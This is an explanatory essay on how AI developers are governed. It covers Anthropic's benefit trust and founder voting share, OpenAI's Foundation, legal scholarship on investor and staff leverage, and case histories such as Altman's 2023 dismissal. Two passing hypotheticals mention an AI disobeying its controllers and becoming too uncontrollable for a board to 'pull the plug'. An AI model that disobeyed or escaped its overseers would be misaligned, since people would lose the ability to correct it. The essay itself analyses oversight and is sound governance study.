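- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on defence and foreign policy, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
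- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

The trustees are accomplished people with reputations to protect, and they have much less to gain from Anthropic's profits than its shareholders do. None is known mainly for AI safety research, and Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Such a body may be able to catch a conflict of interest or a reckless executive, but judging whether a new model is safe takes technical knowledge that the trustees would have to get from someone else. If they get it from Anthropic's staff, they depend on the company they oversee.

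The trust cannot halt a release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They receive advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz says, but mainly by replacing most of the directors, who can then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This power is very strong but clumsy, because a trustee who disliked a launch two weeks away would have to persuade colleagues, find new directors and hope that the new board met in time.

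### Founder control without much ownership

In September 2026, three years after the trust was created, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Until then, investors holding preferred shares had elected one director on their own. With their share, the founders can now outvote everyone else on every seat that the trust does not fill.

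The founders also own ordinary stock, which Lichtenberg puts at about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. That is about 13% of the 13.09 billion shares that Bot Mutiny counted across all classes after the offering. Together with the special share's 50.1%, their Class A votes give them at least 56% of the general vote. The true figure is higher because some of the 13.09 billion shares have no votes.

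Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. With holdings that large, they would hardly be disinterested overseers. They would also keep control of the company. Even if they gave away 98% of their stock, they would own about 0.25% of the company and still cast more than half the votes.

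A defender could reasonably say that this arrangement lets the founders donate their wealth without handing the company to investors. But they could also run the company badly for years while bearing less and less of the financial cost.

The founders have to act as a group. Their special share belongs to a limited liability company with seven members, so four of them can direct the share's votes. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six divide three to three over a merger. If 60% of Class A votes are cast for the merger, 60% of the special share's votes are too, so the public shareholders decide the outcome.

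The share loses its power when fewer than three founders have remained members for 90 days. When three are left, two of them form a majority and can direct half the company's votes. Founder control can therefore become more concentrated as the group shrinks, until it ends. The trust's power has no end date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### Which votes could change the trust

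A commitment is weaker the easier it is to undo, and the trust's designers deliberately left some ways to change it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees and shareholders could change the trust together, as could the trustees and directors before the trust gained its board majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers described this last route as a failsafe to protect shareholders from the trustees. They said the required supermajority would grow over time, because commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful, but their account does not give the percentage. As of October 7, 2026, the charter itself gave shareholders no way to override the trust, according to loops, who inferred that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

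The founders' share could change who benefits from the failsafe. If the rule counts votes as the company does on general matters, the founders' share supplies 50.1% of the votes and all Class A shares together supply 49.9%. If changing the trust requires a fraction S of all votes, the founders then need (S − 0.501) / 0.499 of the Class A votes.

| Votes required to change the trust | Class A support the founders need | Can everyone else do it without the founders' share? |
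|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | No |
| 75% | 50% | No |
| 85% | 70% | No |

The founders already own at least 13% of the Class A shares, so they would need only about another 20% under a two-thirds rule. At every threshold, they could block a change but not make one alone. A failsafe meant to protect investors from the trustees would then work only with the founders' permission. If the trust agreement excludes the founders' share from this vote, investors would have much more power and the founders much less.

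Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is consistent with the existence of Class E stock, which gives employees votes on a few matters and nothing else. On this reading, overruling the trust would require at least four founders plus whatever majority of employees the rules specify. No trustee or outside investor would have to agree.

Many employees joined because they cared about safety, and they could revolt against a proposal to weaken the trust. But they also have a lot of money at stake. By Bot Mutiny's count, options and other stock awards, which companies mostly give to staff, covered another 2.85 billion shares. At the offer price, those would be worth up to $236 billion, before subtracting what holders must pay to exercise their options. An employee vote is therefore a better safeguard against a founder who betrays the mission for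 personal power than against a decision that would make everyone at the company richer.

This affects how much outsiders can infer about Anthropic from the trust. A founder would see a fair chance of escaping the trust later if they expected to keep the staff's loyalty, and a smaller one if they expected resistance. Outsiders can read the voting rules, but they have to guess how loyal the staff would be.

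### Who can see whether the rules work

Anthropic's listing made its structure much easier to examine. In early October, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might limit whom the trust could appoint. Less than three weeks later, the public registration statement explained the five classes of stock and the founders' powers. As a listed company, Anthropic must also keep investors informed of important changes.

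Anthropic has also gone beyond Delaware's reporting rule by promising a public report every year. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress towards five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits widely, and ends with comments from the trust. Anthropic still chose the goals and assessed its own progress. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the company's wider structure also leaves it plenty of room to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

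Former employees could tell outsiders more, if they are free to talk. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic had put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after the public criticised OpenAI for doing the same. The post also calls the trust and board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The founders' share has since reduced investors' formal influence, but not the opacity.

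Someone who sees a breach may not be able to act on it. California and Delaware can demand answers from OpenAI's Foundation because it is a charity, but Anthropic's trust has no comparable public supervisor. The company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but members of the public cannot. Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which lets it skip some of the exchange's usual requirements for independent directors.

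### The two designs compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share dominates the vote for the rest |
| Who removes them? | The Foundation | The trust for its own appointees, and a vote the founders dominate for the rest |
| Who can veto a decision? | The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The trust has no direct veto but can replace most of the board, and the founders can block shareholder votes |
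| Who can change the rules? | The Foundation's chosen board and the shareholders, after notice to the states | The trustees with shareholders, or possibly the founders with employees |
| Who can check? | Two attorneys general, but no public prospectus yet | Investors and the public, through filings and an annual report |

The best argument for OpenAI's design is that one body with a charitable purpose can replace the entire board, and public officials can hold that body to its purpose. No shareholder, however large, can outvote the Foundation. The safety committee can also stop a launch, a power that is far easier to use than dismissing the board. Nonprofit control has already survived one serious attempt to end it, although the attorneys general deserve much of the credit.

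Critics can reply that nearly the same people run the Foundation and the company. A director who has just approved a launch for the company is unlikely to oppose it on behalf of the Foundation. The Foundation also owns a large amount of OpenAI stock, so a delay that costs the company money would leave the Foundation with less to spend on grants. That could influence its directors even if they do not personally profit.

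Another objection is that guardians of a mission can do harm even when they are independent. Fortune (2026) describes a paper on this "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice cream maker whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever. According to the paper, such guardians may hurt investors and damage the mission they are supposed to protect. Fried, who co-wrote the paper, thinks OpenAI's restructuring left the underlying problem unsolved. If he is right, adding independent members to the Foundation's board would fix the overlap but make this danger worse.

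Anthropic separates the overseers from the managers more cleanly. The trustees do not sit on the board or own a stake that rises with the company's value. The founders cannot choose most of the directors, and the trustees cannot win a general shareholder vote, so each group limits the other. Both groups are also well protected from investors. In the Associated Press article, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors had a duty to accept it. Anthropic's directors could turn down such an offer for the sake of the mission, and the founders could vote down a merger even if every other shareholder supported it.

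The case against it begins with the founders' power. They are chief executive, president and board chair, and they hold more than half the general vote. Investors would normally restrain a founder, but here they cannot. That leaves the trustees to restrain them. The trustees work part-time, depend on the company for much of their information, and, when loops wrote in October, had left one of their four board seats empty for more than four months.

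Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". If the trustees wanted to hold back a model that most founders and staff believed the company had to release to keep up with its rivals, they could replace enough directors to stop it. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees could respond by changing the trust, and the outcome might depend on which group acted first.

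## Legal scholarship: whether formal power decides what a developer does

The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board can replace the directors to whom its managers answer, and the OpenAI Foundation can do the same at OpenAI. Several legal scholars doubt that such powers decide much by themselves, because a company also depends on people who can refuse to fund it, supply it or work for it. Weiss, who makes this argument in the most detail, asks whether governments should encourage or require unusual structures at AI startups, and sets two conditions for doing so. The structures would have to change decisions at many kinds of startup, and the harm they prevent would have to outweigh the useful innovation they hold back. Weiss does not judge OpenAI or Anthropic, because two companies are too few to generalise from.

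### Why honest overseers might give in

Venture capital firms usually invest in rounds. When a startup runs low on cash, its existing investors can refuse to fund the next round, which makes other investors wary. The existing investors can therefore demand a faster launch even without a board seat. A technology company that supplies computing power has similar leverage, as does a founder whose departure would ruin the business. Weiss cites Sam Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 as an example of informal control defeating formal control.

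Weiss then shows why even perfectly public-spirited overseers might yield to an investor. In the example, a startup has a product and could add a safety feature that would make it worth 10 more to society. Its only investor threatens to cut off funding unless the startup releases the product at once. Without funding the company would close, an outcome worth 0 to society.

| Value to society if released now | Value with the feature | Overseers' choice without the threat | Overseers' choice under the threat | Loss to society |
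|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | Close the company | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Close the company | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, the overseers accept a product worth 5 because the alternative is nothing. More virtuous overseers would do the same. Weiss argues that only "fundamentalists", who would minimise risk above all else, could withstand all such pressure, but they would also block products that do more good than harm.

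This logic is sound if the investor would carry out the threat. Suppose the investor would earn 20 from an immediate release, 17 from a release with the feature, and nothing from closing the company. If the overseers held firm, the investor should back down. It might still close one startup to frighten the others it has funded. But overseers with a reputation for stubbornness could do well without being fundamentalists, because an investor who expects a refusal gains little by making the threat.

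Formal power also matters more in this example than it may seem. If the investor controlled the board, it could order the launch without threatening anyone. Because the overseers hold formal power, the investor has to use a threat that would be expensive to carry out.

The evidence about staged funding comes from startups with few backers, and Anthropic stopped resembling them when it went public. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell and push down the share price, but they cannot take back the money the company raised. Dependence on computing power is harder to escape. OpenAI still relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud services, and some of Anthropic's suppliers own its shares. A rich developer can spread its orders among suppliers if the others have spare capacity, but it may still depend heavily on its founders.

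### Whether overseers know enough

The people in charge may approve a dangerous launch because they have something to gain or because they misunderstand the risk. Having no financial stake helps only with the first problem. In a related passage that Weiss quotes, Tallarita (2023) argues in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that directors whom investors cannot fire are less likely to do what investors want, but will not necessarily choose what is best for society.

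Weiss distinguishes technical skill from policy skill. It takes technical skill to judge how likely an AI controlling nuclear missiles is to disobey, though anyone can see that disobedience would be catastrophic. It takes policy skill to foresee how an AI that picks songs will affect cultural diversity, even if the AI itself is easy to understand. Founders usually have more technical skill than their overseers because they have spent years on the problem. Overseers who know less, and who suspect the founders of chasing profit, may block a product that the founders correctly say is safe. They are less likely to doubt founders who warn that their own product is dangerous.

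Good intentions do not guarantee good judgement. The claim that founders judge better is empirical and rests on research about startups. Their advantage should be greatest before there is a product for outsiders to test. The chief executive of a large developer also relies on other people's test results, and overseers could read the same results if they had access.

According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees of Anthropic's trust can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, which could plausibly include technical advice. This right is most useful to trustees who already know what to ask for. The company can refuse a request to protect confidential customer information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees must also consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing new trustees, which gives the people they oversee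 some influence over who becomes a trustee.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can get private advice from an AI and so has less reason to confide in directors. In the model, companies respond by making boards less independent, which restores the flow of information but weakens supervision. Directors who use AI themselves recover only part of what they lost. The model describes companies in general, and nobody has yet shown that AI developers' boards behave this way.

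### What a profit cap does to owners

A profit cap restrains only owners who mainly want profits from their shares. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to their work or to sell them computing power, and a cap does not limit those benefits. Weiss reports that deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital that generative AI startups raised in 2023, up to mid-October. This figure includes money that other investors put into the same deals, so it overstates the corporate share. In a 2021 survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic goals.

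Some of OpenAI's investors evidently did care about the cap. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on the company removing it within two years. Investors probably wouldn't have asked for that if they thought the cap was too high to ever affect them.

Weiss also argues that capping owners' payouts can turn them against safety. Suppose a startup worth $100 million has two equal owners, and a safety feature is equally likely to raise its value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million by costing more than it saves. An owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average, and so supports the feature. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, and so opposes it unless they are public-spirited enough to accept an average loss of $2.5 million. An owner capped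 at $5 million has no financial reason to object, because they receive $5 million either way, and a cap of $500 million has no effect because the payout never reaches it.

The arithmetic is right, but the feature in this example is a gamble, and many safety measures are more like insurance. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of being worth $120 million and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worthless. Longer testing would prevent the accident and make the company worth $105 million for certain. The uncapped owner expects $54 million without the testing and $52.5 million with it, so would rather skip it. The owner capped at $50 million expects $45 million without the testing and $50 million with it, so wants it done. A cap makes owners dislike financial risk, which favours safety when the safety measure reduces that risk.

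### What an ordinary corporation can already do

Ordinary corporate law already leaves directors free to spend on safety, and Weiss adds that founders can get stronger protection by contract. Startups routinely give investors a veto over matters such as dividends, and they could give overseers a similar veto over risky releases. In 2024 Delaware passed a provision, section 122(18), that expressly lets a company promise not to take certain actions without a particular shareholder's consent.

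That argument shows that overseers can hold a veto without a PBC, but a PBC could still make the veto more secure. Weiss accepts that profit-minded shareholders of an ordinary corporation might challenge such a contract as a breach of the directors' duty to them. A PBC's directors would have an easier defence, because their duty is not to shareholders alone.

Weiss expects few such lawsuits, because venture capitalists rarely sue founders. A hedge fund that buys shares on the stock exchange has much less reason not to sue. The legal protection of the PBC form may therefore matter more to Anthropic now than before it went public.

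### Who can afford an unusual structure

Investors who cannot force the sale of a struggling company may pay less for its shares. Founders may put in less effort if outsiders can dismiss them over a debatable safety judgement, and recruits may prefer a rival whose shares have no profit cap. Venture firms meet dozens of startups for each one they fund, so Weiss thinks an odd legal form can be enough to make them lose interest. Weiss cites a 2021 study by Dorff and colleagues that counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs from 2013 to 2019, compared with 50,000 venture capital investments overall. Such investments are rare, but that could be because few founders choose the form.

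Famous founders can avoid much of the financial cost of an unusual structure. Anthropic raised $124 million, $580 million and $450 million in its first three main funding rounds, while the median startup raised $11 million, $23 million and $25 million at the same stages. If famous founders can adopt such a structure at little cost whatever their motives, it may be better evidence of their bargaining power than of their sincerity.

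A startup can also adopt a weak version that looks good but doesn't change who has real control or who gets the profits. In a summary of an earlier draft, Weiss suggested that these structures might be better understood as "PR instruments" that advertise a commitment to safety without enforcing it.

The costs of these structures are a good reason not to require them of every AI startup, but a much weaker reason to exempt the largest developers, which can raise billions of dollars on unusual terms and build the models that worry the public most.

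### Staff and suppliers who own shares

Weiss's example involves a single threat, while *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, describes how a company might lose its mission over several years. The chapter takes the term "amoral drift" from the professors Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about listed companies. In their account, a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company, planning to make more money by running it less responsibly. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Directors who want to keep control adopt the bidder's methods before a bid arrives. Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, for example through unequal voting rights or a board like that of a charitable foundation.

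According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders but created a more dangerous group, "superstakeholders", who are employees and suppliers with valuable stakes in the company. A leading researcher with millions of dollars in shares wants profit, as a small shareholder does, but has far more leverage to push for it. Employees paid only a salary also have leverage, but they tend to prefer a stable employer to a risky one. OpenAI's employees sold shares in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work.

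The theory explains why removing shareholders' votes may not be enough, but it is hard to test, and the chapter acknowledges that its account of OpenAI is speculative. Employees may back a chief executive because they trust him or believe in the work, and outsiders can't distinguish those motives from a wish to protect their shares. At Anthropic, the founders' special share guards against a hostile bid but does nothing about the staff's large holdings of options and other stock awards.

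The chapter also points out a gap in the enforcement of Anthropic's trust. Shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but they would have little reason to sue trustees who let it release a profitable, unsafe product.

One possible remedy is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Whoever measured safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, which may be long before a danger appears. Another remedy is debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Existing owners would have a financial reason to keep the company to its mission, because the new shares would dilute their stakes. The company could also pay staff with the borrowed cash instead of shares. According to the chapter, though, it would probably not find enough investors willing to lend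 on such terms.

### How much the trust's designers claim

Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believe safety and commercial success go together. If they are right, pressure for profit will often push the company toward safety, because customers and regulators punish dangerous products. But the founders also believe that Anthropic must lead commercially to lead on safety. Overseers who share that belief have a reason to approve almost any launch that keeps the company ahead, much as the overseers in Weiss's example release a product to keep the company alive.

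The trust's designers did not present it as a replacement for public rules, so their view is closer to Tallarita's than it may appear when builders are contrasted with critics. He accepts that good corporate governance can help during a transition, but says it "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He argues that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". That objection would apply even if the overseers were experts whom nobody could pressure.

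### Proposed repairs

Gadinis (2026), in slides for a class on corporate AI law, says that a company's form distributes authority over safety decisions while "leaving the answers to be supplied elsewhere". To put people who can supply answers on the board, Fan and Nguyen propose that state law require AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They model it on the audit committee that oversees a listed American company's accounts. The safety committee would keep up with the technology's risks, recommend rules for managing them and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they badly need, but think the danger justifies it.

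Outsiders could learn nothing about the founders' motives from a compulsory committee, but the founders could not quietly abolish it. In the earlier example of a board that launches a model despite its safety staff's warning, three directors would have understood the memo and could have argued for a delay. But the proposal gives them no veto, so the rest of the board could outvote them. OpenAI's existing committee, by contrast, can halt a release. Fan and Nguyen also want the board to prioritise safety for the shareholders' benefit, so the board might still give little weight to a danger that affects only other people. And since each state writes its own company law, a developer could avoid the rule by incorporating in a state without it.

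Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, focuses more on the staff who inform the board. At OpenAI in October 2024, a Preparedness Team studied models' dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to alert management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, so the directors depended for information on people chosen by the executive they were supposed to supervise. The group's members changed every year, and the published rules did not protect them from dismissal.

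Caputo's model is the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms, can be dismissed only for good cause and do not rely on Congress for money. He proposes that an AI developer's board approve appointments to the safety teams, that team members be protected from removal, and that a separate fund pay for their work even if the company stops growing. The safety staff in the launch example could then send their memo to the board without risking their jobs.

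The board could still ignore the memo. Staff would also have weaker protection than public officials, who are protected by law, because a company can rewrite its own rules. If the company dismissed staff in breach of contract, they would usually win money rather than get their jobs back. Caputo accepts that his plan would slow companies down and that they would still need outside regulation.

Weiss would let companies choose their own structures but change what regulators examine. Before giving a developer credit for its structure, regulators should ask who is indispensable to the company and how money and control actually flow. Oversight is more likely to work if the company does not depend on a single investor, supplier or founder, and if its investors do no other business with it. Mature technology also helps, as do risks that call mainly for policy judgement.

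To check this, a regulator would need to see supply contracts, loan terms, staff shareholdings and executives' outside investments. Private companies publish little of this information, so the regulator would probably need legal power to demand it. The regulator could then tell before a launch whether a supplier could punish the board for delaying it, but would need separate powers to order a delay.

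## Case histories: how the structures behaved under pressure

Scholars who doubt that formal power decides much often cite OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. It is the best documented of five episodes in which an AI developer's structure, or a promise made under it, came under pressure. The others are DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google, xAI's decision to stop being a benefit corporation, and two decisions that Anthropic made in February 2026.

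### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board formally had complete control of OpenAI. A majority of its six members could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors, including Microsoft, could not elect directors. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But she said the structure also depended on managers keeping the board informed, and the directors came to doubt what Altman was telling them.

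Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). The document ran to 52 pages. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that, by some accounts, much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The alleged lies and omissions concerned OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's ownership of its startup fund and the release of products including ChatGPT.

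Another director, Helen Toner, had co-written *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET report on costly signals. The report portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Toner, Altman responded by lying to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). The board was already discussing whether to dismiss him.

On November 16, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo signed a document that fired Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

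Within days, more than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered to hire all of them to work under Altman. Murati signed first, although she had helped build the case against Altman. She expected the letter to fail, and texted him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

People usually give something up when they leave a job, but Microsoft's offer would have let OpenAI's staff keep their colleagues, their leader and their main supplier of computing power. The shares of those who stayed under the old board could have lost much of their value as colleagues left. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore attributes the reversal to Microsoft and an irreplaceable workforce, not to ordinary shareholders.

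If the directors had refused the staff's demands and the staff had left, the board would have kept legal control of an almost empty organisation while the same researchers built the same technology at Microsoft, so even a director who cared only about safety might have preferred to give in. In Weiss's example, an investor who threatens to close a startup would lose its own money by doing so. OpenAI's staff would have lost little by leaving, which made their threat more believable.

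Looking for a way out, the directors replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, and met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Toner testified that the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Sutskever said he was not excited about it. A merger would have preserved the mission only if the staff had agreed to work for Anthropic, and most had just threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft.

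Sutskever then changed sides, signed the employees' letter and voted to reinstate Altman. In *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, Hemmadi (2026) attributes the reversal to his fear that OpenAI would collapse. That explanation is plausible, but he also had a large financial stake in the company. His shares were worth about $7 billion by the time he testified in May 2026.

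Microsoft's intentions are disputed. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's return and was trying to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also wanted to stop Altman and Greg Brockman from starting a competitor. Altman's texts from that weekend suggest Nadella was more closely involved. Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a configuration D'Angelo was proposing to the board, and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". Whatever Nadella intended, his job offer undermined the board by giving OpenAI's employees somewhere else to work.

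Altman returned within five days of the announcement, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. According to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. In 2024 Altman had told a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. In court he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. Every step was therefore legally valid, even though the directors gave up most of their seats to people acceptable to Altman.

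Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was worried because the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which prepared for the arrival of AGI. The old board might have prevented this, but OpenAI dissolved the team a year after the crisis and could have had reasons unrelated to the change of directors.

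The episode is good evidence that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive can be of little use if the staff will follow that person elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that such a board will always lose, because these directors handled the dismissal badly. Toner acknowledged that they had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at their personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Lopatto (2026) reports that Nadella, who could not get an explanation from them, called it "sort of amateur city". Some testimony blamed bad legal advice, but experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

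Toner thinks Murati could have changed the outcome by telling employees that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner has an obvious interest in an account that spreads the blame. But the staff were choosing between a leader they knew and a board that would not explain its decision, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would have done if they had read the 52 pages.

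Altman's dismissal involved more than a conflict between safety and profit. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related", and Altman denies trying to deceive anyone. Musk's lawyers presented hours of testimony about the dismissal, but the jury decided the case on time limits, the Daily Journal reported, and did not judge whose account was right.

### DeepMind asks Google for independence

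Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014 for about $650 million, and from then on had the final say over its budget, leadership and legal form. DeepMind had no overseers with powers of their own. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder who had owned 21% of DeepMind before the sale, later said that joining Google had let the laboratory run independently and do pure research, but this independence lasted only as long as Google allowed it.

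Hassabis spent years trying to secure DeepMind's independence from Google. When Google reorganised itself under the holding company Alphabet in 2015, he wanted DeepMind to become a separate unit. According to people familiar with the discussions, executives refused because AI was too strategically important and Google was DeepMind's only customer. DeepMind's leaders nevertheless told staff at a retreat in Scotland in 2017 that they planned to break away. People who know Hassabis say he believed that a laboratory free of Google's profit motive would develop AI more responsibly.

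In April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off talks about giving it an independent legal structure. DeepMind's managers had wanted this structure because their research was sensitive, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. British filings show that over the five years to 2024 it spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's money on operations and earned all its revenue from within Alphabet. Its researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they would have needed another company to pay for their computing power.

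Hassabis had considerable informal influence. Former colleagues say he gave low priority to a project applying AI to financial trading, even though it might have made money. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet merged its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind and put him in charge of both. He gained authority over more of Google's AI research than an independent DeepMind would have had, but Alphabet could take that authority back.

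In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind and became Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Any protection that DeepMind's research had from Hassabis's personal standing now depends on Kavukcuoglu's, whereas a legal right to independence would have passed to him with the job. Jeff Dean, Google's previous chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. It may be easier to negotiate a separate legal form when starting a company than after selling one.

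The failed talks are evidence that owning DeepMind gave Google the power to get its way, but not that independence would have made DeepMind safer or less safe, because nobody can observe what an independent DeepMind would have done. It would probably still have bought computing power from Google or a competitor, so it might have faced the same pressure as OpenAI's nonprofit. The accounts of the negotiations also come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to make Hassabis or Google look better.

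### xAI drops its benefit status

As a Nevada benefit corporation, xAI had to consider the public as well as its shareholders. But shareholders could vote to end that status, and no trust, charity or public official could stop them. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, a few months after Elon Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its commitment to remain a nonprofit.

xAI did not announce the change. It became widely known in August 2025, about fifteen months later, when CNBC reported it from Nevada state records. In the meantime, well-informed people, including the management professor Marquis, continued to describe xAI as a benefit corporation.

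The delay made benefit corporation status a weaker signal, because people can criticise a company for breaking a public promise only if they notice. xAI's filing was a public record, yet for over a year hardly anyone seems to have looked at it. Benefit corporations would find it harder to give up their status unnoticed if they had to tell the public first.

It is unclear what pressure led xAI to make the change, or whether the company behaved differently afterwards. No court had tested what the status required of xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that at the 2026 trial, Musk agreed under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that xAI suffers from "some safety risk", apparently the risk that comes with running an AI company for profit. Musk added that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into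 one. xAI was a for-profit company throughout, so that objection did not apply to it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. The promise was in a company policy rather than the corporate charter, so the voting rules that protect the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not cover it. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust.

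In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its main argument was that one developer's pause would do little for safety if its competitors carried on. Suppose a careful leading developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 6% chance. If a careful leader pauses and a careless rival overtakes it, the risk triples, unless the rival follows its example and slows down too.

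The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have anticipated it in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close behind, because that is when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. If developers may drop the promise for that reason, it doesn't bind them when it is most needed. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, so if they all accept it, none of them pauses.

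In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic took a similar position in its October registration statement. The company would accept outside evaluators working on its premises, but it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing is weak evidence of that willingness, because it was written for people deciding whether to buy shares, but it does confirm that Anthropic had not returned to its earlier promise eight months after dropping it.

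A promise to slow down if others do could still help bring about an agreement among developers, provided each could check that the others were complying. But it makes Anthropic's decision depend partly on its competitors, which the 2023 promise did not.

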